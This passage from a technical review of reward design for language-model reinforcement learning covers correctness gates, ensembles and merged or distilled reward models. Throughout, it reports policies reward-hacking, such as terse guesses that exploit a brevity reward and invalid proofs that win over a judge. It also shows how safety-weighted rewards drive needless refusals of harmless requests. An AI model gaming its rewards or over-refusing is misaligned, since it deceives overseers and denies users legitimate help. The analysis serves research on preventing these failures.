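When the correctness and brevity rewards were summed equally, the policy wrote nine-token guesses instead of solving problems. With the gate, it kept most of the accuracy of correctness-only training and shortened answers by 44%. About 33% of its answers were both correct and short, compared with 21% under the equal sum and 12% under correctness alone. The brevity reward still lowered pass@4 by 5.3 points, so users who care only about accuracy would do better without it.

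A weight of 0.1 on the auxiliary reward worked well for negative answers but failed for brevity. On a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it failed for both. Li and colleagues tried five weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for negative answers on that model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative.

The minimum failed for a different reason. It rewards only answers that are both correct and short, so a long correct answer earns nothing. At first, only 0.3% of the policy's answers met both conditions, so the policy had little chance to learn careful reasoning. Short guesses were right about 20% of the time, which made them the easiest way to earn the reward. The gate rewards correct answers of any length, so the policy can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

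The constraint, adapted from the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, required an average auxiliary reward of at least 0.5. The weight on brevity began at 0.5 and fell to zero within about 20 updates, once nearly every answer was short. Training then continued on correctness alone, but the policy never recovered, probably because it no longer wrote any long solutions that the correctness reward could reinforce. This was a harsh test of constraints, because it makes no sense to require half of all answers to be negative when only 5% should be. Requiring a minimum level of correctness might have worked better.

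The gate also worked on programming problems, where the auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. The 4-billion-parameter model reached a pass@4 of 0.595 with the gate, 0.593 with correctness alone and 0.350 with the equal sum. Its programs ran about 11% faster with the gate than with correctness alone. Li and colleagues found that the gate gave similar protection against the negative-answer reward in two Llama models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

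All the auxiliary rewards were synthetic, with sharp cut-offs that made them easy to exploit. Real ratings of clarity or style might cause less damage. The anchor was also unusually reliable, because known solutions or program tests determined whether an answer was correct. The method assumes one primary goal, so it doesn't settle what to do when helpfulness and safety both matter for their own sake. The proofs cover only two yes-or-no rewards.

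### Hard and soft gates

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, used a similar gate to reward good mathematical reasoning. A language model acts as a judge, deciding whether an answer is correct and rating its reasoning $p$ from 1 to 5. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\min(1,\,p/4) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A correct answer receives a reward of 0.8 if its reasoning score is 2 and 1 if the score is 4, while a wrong answer receives 0 however convincing it sounds. Many of the problems ask for a proof of a stated result, so without the gate a policy could get rewarded for copying the conclusion and surrounding it with invalid steps.

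Tu and colleagues compared this hard gate with a soft gate, which gives wrong answers some reward, and with an ordinary weighted sum:

| Rule | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a reasoning score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The order fits the theory, but the test set had only 46 problems. The hard gate beat the soft gate by the equivalent of two problems and no gate by three. In the paper's other comparisons, repeated runs of the same method differed from their average by up to two problems, so this experiment is weak evidence that hard gates work better.

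The training used groups of two answers, where GRPO ignores the size of the gap between rewards, so an ungated reward is especially risky. If both answers are wrong and one sounds slightly better, an ungated reward reinforces the better-sounding one as strongly as it would reinforce a correct answer over a wrong one. Under the hard gate, both answers earn zero and the policy doesn't change.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends a smooth gate instead. Verma trained an agent to answer questions with a search tool, at first using a weighted sum of five terms as the reward: a score for the correct answer, a bonus for basing it on the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and badly formed tool calls. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of new questions answered exactly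 right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Verma then multiplied the other terms by a function of correctness:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B$$

$F$ is the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and $B$ is the total of the other four terms. If $B$ is 0.4, the reward is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.62 for an answer with half the maximum overlap, and 1.29 for a perfect match. Verma argues that a smooth gate gives more useful feedback than a sudden switch because the reward rises gradually as answers improve.

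The two recommendations conflict less than their names suggest. Verma's gate also gives no reward to completely wrong answers, whereas the soft gate of Tu and colleagues gives them some. A smooth gate makes sense when correctness comes in degrees, and a hard one when an answer is either right or wrong. The overlap score can still be misleading, because an answer with the wrong date may share most of its words with the correct answer.

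Verma's formula also removes penalties when an answer is wrong, so an agent that searches 20 times and still fails isn't penalized for the extra searches. Treating safety penalties this way would be a serious mistake, because an answer that was both wrong and dangerous would receive no penalty for harm. Developers should therefore put bonuses behind a correctness gate and leave penalties for harm outside it.

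### When the gate rarely opens

A gate can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. With a correctness gate, every reward in those groups is zero, so GRPO makes no reward-based update. This avoids reinforcing bad behavior, but it wastes the computation used to generate and score the answers.

Verma suggests first training the policy on examples of good answers, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems. Partial credit needs care because it may give the policy another easy way to earn reward. A safety threshold can avoid the problem by rewarding improvements below the threshold, as the formula with $s-1$ does.

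### Errors in the gating score

In a weighted sum, an error of 0.1 in the safety score changes the reward by 0.1 times the safety weight, but at a threshold the same error can decide whether helpfulness counts at all. Suppose an answer's true safety is 0.75, the threshold is 0.8, and the safety model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The answer then has a 31% chance of passing. If the policy writes 16 such answers with independent errors, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one passes, and selection by helpfulness can then favour it.

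Averaging four safety models with independent errors lowers the chance that a single answer wrongly passes the gate to 16%, but the chance that at least one of 16 does is still 94%. If the models make the same errors, averaging helps even less. The gating score should therefore come from the ensemble's most accurate models and be checked most often against fresh labels. In Tu and colleagues' method, the same judge controls the gate and rates the reasoning, so an invalid proof that the judge mistakes for a valid one can earn the full reward.

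### Refusals when safety outranks everything

A developer can raise the threshold to guard against such errors, but this also rejects more good answers. Of the four answers at the start, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves only C, the nearly useless one. Strict ordering has the same effect however safe the answers already are, because it prefers a refusal with a safety score of 1.0 to a full, careful answer with 0.9. Yuan and colleagues note that too much emphasis on harmlessness makes models refuse legitimate requests.

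Rewarding indirect help makes refusals more useful, but a policy may still refuse too often if refusals that politely offer alternatives reliably score well on both helpfulness and safety. For example, a refusal with 0.7 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety has a product of 0.7, while a full answer with 0.9 and 0.75 has a product of 0.675. If the safety model has underrated a harmless answer about medicine or chemistry, the policy is rewarded for withholding useful information from the user. Developers can detect this by measuring how often the policy refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

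## Cutting the cost of running many reward models

Most of the methods above need a score from every reward model for every answer. As a rough rule, a network performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. If the policy and all the reward models have 8 billion parameters each, writing a token takes 16 billion operations, training on it takes 48 billion, and scoring it takes 16 billion per reward model. The total per token is 80 billion with one reward model, 144 billion with five and 592 billion with 33.

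Each model also occupies 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, so five models fill an 80 GB chip. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the overhead prohibitive and replaces the ensemble with a single model that predicts several quantiles of the reward. The gap between quantiles measures uncertainty, but ensemble weighting no longer applies because there is only one model.

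Other designs keep some form of ensemble. The table compares their costs for five members of 8 billion parameters:

| Design | Operations to score a token | Memory | When weights can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 80 billion | 80 GB | At any time |
| One network with five heads | 16 billion | 16 GB | At any time |
| One network with five adapters | 80 billion | 16.2 GB | At any time |
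| Five models merged into one | 16 billion | 16 GB | After a new merge |
| Small model trained on the combined score | 0.8 billion | 0.8 GB | After new training |

The adapters here have 20 million parameters each, and the small model has 400 million.

### Several heads on one network

The way to keep separate scores that takes the least compute is to give one network several heads. The design resembles the reward models with one head per attribute, except that every head predicts the same quality. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on a shared network with three full reward models. The reward models and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and a gold model with 6.7 billion was used to measure true quality. Both ensembles used the minimum score as the reward.

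Over 15 epochs of PPO, the two ensembles led to similar gold scores, while with a single reward model the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. The shared network needed one pass through the comparison data and each full model needed three, so the full ensemble took about nine times as much computation to train. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the full models for only one pass, the full ensemble no longer prevented overoptimization. The gold model came from the same family as the reward models, which probably made its judgements easier to learn than people's.

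In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) built a ten-head ensemble to study how much reward models vary. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with one head, then added nine more heads, froze the network and trained only the heads. The ten heads have 20,480 parameters in total. The ensemble takes up 9.34 GB on disk, compared with about 90 GB for ten full models. Training took 51 hours for the first model and 7 more for the heads.

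The heads' scores for the same answer varied widely, with a variance that averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. Arbitrary constants in the heads' scores can't explain all of this variation, because the difference between two answers' scores also varied from head to head.

This disagreement may still have little to do with the answers. When linear heads are trained on the same data over a frozen network, the Bradley–Terry loss normally has one best solution, which all the heads would reach with enough training. They differ because they start from different random values and stop training before they reach it. At the learning rate Banerjee and colleagues used, a parameter could move by only about 0.02 during training, and random starting values are often about that size. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles whose heads are small networks, and adds a penalty that keeps each head near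 its random start to preserve diversity.

Linear heads also limit what reweighting can achieve. If $h$ is the network's representation of an answer and $a_k$ the parameters of head k, the combined reward is

$$\sum_k w_k\, a_k^\top h = \Big(\sum_k w_k a_k\Big)^{\!\top} h$$

A weighted average of the scores from linear heads on a shared network equals the score of a single head with averaged parameters, so changing the weights can't compensate for what the shared network misses. The separate scores are more useful for rules that a single head can't reproduce, such as taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement.

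Banerjee and colleagues used the disagreement to control how far the policy may drift. They multiplied the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of its scores, and trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with this rule and 80 with an ordinary penalty. A larger reward model scored 5% of the first group below the starting policy, compared with 29% of the second. Average quality did not differ significantly between the groups. However, variances above 4 also make the penalty several times stronger overall, and a uniformly stronger penalty might have reduced the risk as much.

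### Adapters

Members can differ more if each one also changes the network a little. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by freezing a large matrix of parameters and adding a correction, the product of two narrow matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million parameters, while a correction of width 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A member's corrections together form its adapter. If the network has M parameters, each head has L and each adapter has A, k full members need k(M + L) parameters, k heads on one shared network need M + kL, and k heads with adapters need M + k(L + A).

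Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the three designs in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, using three-member ensembles based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters alone worked poorly because the original network had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore trained the whole network with three heads on one set of comparisons, then trained a separate adapter and head for each member on another set.

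In best-of-n selection, the adapter ensemble and the full ensemble did best. With PPO, Zhang and colleagues couldn't load three full reward models at once, and the adapter ensemble did better than the shared heads. On MT-Bench, policies trained with adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and those trained with shared heads scored 4.20 ± 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. Averaging the reward models' scores worked about as well as subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

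Adapters save much more memory than computation. Each adapter alters the network's internal calculations, so every member needs its own pass through the network, but a developer can retrain one unreliable member without touching the others.

Members with shared heads or adapters start from the same pretrained network, so they probably share more errors than members with different pretraining. Using several prompts with one model also saves memory, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found it a poor substitute for using different models. Averaged over three test sets, the best reward model selected a correct answer 78.2% of the time with one prompt and 77.0% with five. The five most accurate reward models together reached 82.3%.

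### Merging the parameters

Weight averaging combines the members before they score anything. (The "weights" in this name are the network's parameters, not the weights on members.) Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, start from one pretrained model and train M reward models on the same comparisons, with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints. They then average each parameter across the models:

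$$\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Averaging the parameters of several reward models produces one model of the original size. This works when the models share the same pretraining, because their parameters stay close enough to average. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. In tests on summaries, the merged model was at least as accurate as its members were on average.

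Merging parameters can suppress features learned by only some members more strongly than averaging scores does. Ramé and colleagues explain why with a simplified two-layer network, in which a feature of the answer affects the score only if the first layer detects it and the second layer uses it. If a fraction p of the members have learned the feature, averaging their scores gives it a strength of p. Averaging their parameters multiplies its strength by p in each layer, giving p². A quirk learned by one member in five therefore keeps 20% of its influence in an ordinary ensemble and 4% in a merged model. A bias that every member has learned keeps all of its influence in both.

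This helps when the quirk is a memorised labelling error. With 25% of the training labels flipped, the merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ordinary ensemble did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. But if one member in five has learned to recognise a dangerous drug dose, merging also weakens that ability.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning with six merged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the training data, so the win rate can't be used to detect errors in that model's preferences. Merging ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking further but didn't raise peak quality. Merged pairs also did better than ordinary ensembles of two, the only ensemble size the researchers had the resources to test.

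### Training experts and then merging them

Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, avoid training several complete models. They copy some layers of one reward model to make eight versions, called experts. One expert processes every token and has a fixed weight $\alpha$. A small router divides the remaining weight among two, four or six of the others, depending on the token. After training, the method merges the experts in each layer:

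$$\Theta = \alpha\,\Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{7}\bar g_e\,\Theta_e$$

Here $\Theta_0$ denotes the parameters of the shared expert, $\Theta_e$ denotes those of expert e, and $\bar g_e$ is the average weight that expert e received on a small set of calibration examples. Of the four values of $\alpha$ tested, 0.5 worked best, with the shared expert supplying half of the merged layer, and 0.9 worked worst.

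The merged model was more accurate than a single ordinary reward model on all three preference datasets. With six active experts, it also beat four-model ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or a penalty for disagreement, but it led the best of them by only 0.2 to 2.6 points. Two of the test sets had 500 pairs each, so each accuracy measured on them has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

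When Fu and Xue trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty, a larger reward model gave higher scores to policies trained with UMM-RM than to those trained with the ensembles. The results were closer when a small GPT-4.1 model compared the policies directly. Against the policy trained on the mean of four reward models, the policy trained with six-expert UMM-RM won 22.0% of comparisons, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. UMM-RM's main advantage over an ensemble is therefore that it scores an answer in one pass instead of four.

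### Changing weights after a merge

A merged model gives each answer one score, so a developer can't see whether one member gave it 2.0 while the others gave it about 0.2. This means the minimum, the disagreement penalty and the distance rule can't be used. Standardization also has to happen before the merge.

A developer who keeps the original models on disk can still reweight them occasionally by merging them again with unequal weights, $\phi = \sum_k w_k\phi_k$, which requires no training. *Merge and Guide* (2025) supports this approach with tests of value models, which guide a language model as it generates text. A single merged model closely matched a weighted combination of separate models across several trade-offs between dimensions, although the separate models did slightly better in one case involving humour.

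Choosing new weights requires evidence about each member, which the merged model can't provide. The developer could run the original members on a small sample of the policy's answers, obtain trusted labels for some of those answers, and merge the members again if one has become unreliable. With five members and a 1% sample, running the members adds 5% to the compute used for scoring with the merged model. This approach wouldn't work for UMM-RM, whose experts are parts of one network and don't produce separate scores.

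Gates need a separate score for each dimension of every answer. If a developer merges a safety model with a helpfulness model, the gate no longer has a safety score to use in determining whether helpfulness should count. Merging only models that score the same dimension is safer.

### Distilling the combined score

Distillation trains a small model, called the student, to predict the ensemble's output. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used it to reduce the compute needed to run Weaver, their weighted ensemble of 33 models. Their student has about 400 million parameters. It reads a question and answer together and learns to predict the probability of correctness that Weaver calculated from its members' votes.

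The student kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy according to the abstract, or 98.2% according to the detailed results. The student reduced the computation for checking answers by up to 99.97%. Total computation, including writing 100 answers to each question, fell by about 97%. The student runs on a single chip, whereas each of the largest ensemble members needed a machine with eight.

The student needs a lot of scored answers from similar questions. The table shows how often it selected a correct answer, averaged over the four test sets:

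| Share of the data used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 75.3% |
| 50% | 81.5% |
| 80% | 86.0% |
| Full ensemble, no student | 87.9% |

With 5% of the data, the student did no better than taking the language model's first answer. Training on 80% of the data for the 500 questions in MATH500, with 100 answers each, requires 1.32 million scores from the 33 members. Distillation therefore saves computation only if the student then checks many more answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained and tested the student on the same kinds of questions, so it might do worse on others.

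Distillation fixes the weights at the values they had when the ensemble labelled the training data. The student learns only the combined score, so it can't predict the score under different weights. If the members' scores were stored, the developer can easily calculate new targets for old answers, but must then retrain the student. Labelling new kinds of answers requires running the whole ensemble again.

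Those new answers would appear constantly in reinforcement learning. The policy could learn to exploit both the student's own mistakes and those the student copied from the ensemble. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the student only to select among answers from a fixed language model, so their results don't show how quickly this would happen.

A student could instead have a separate output to predict each member's score. The developer could then change the members' weights at any time, and running the student would take little more compute than running one small model. But because the outputs would share a network, one might fail to reproduce the rare cases in which its member disagreed with the rest.
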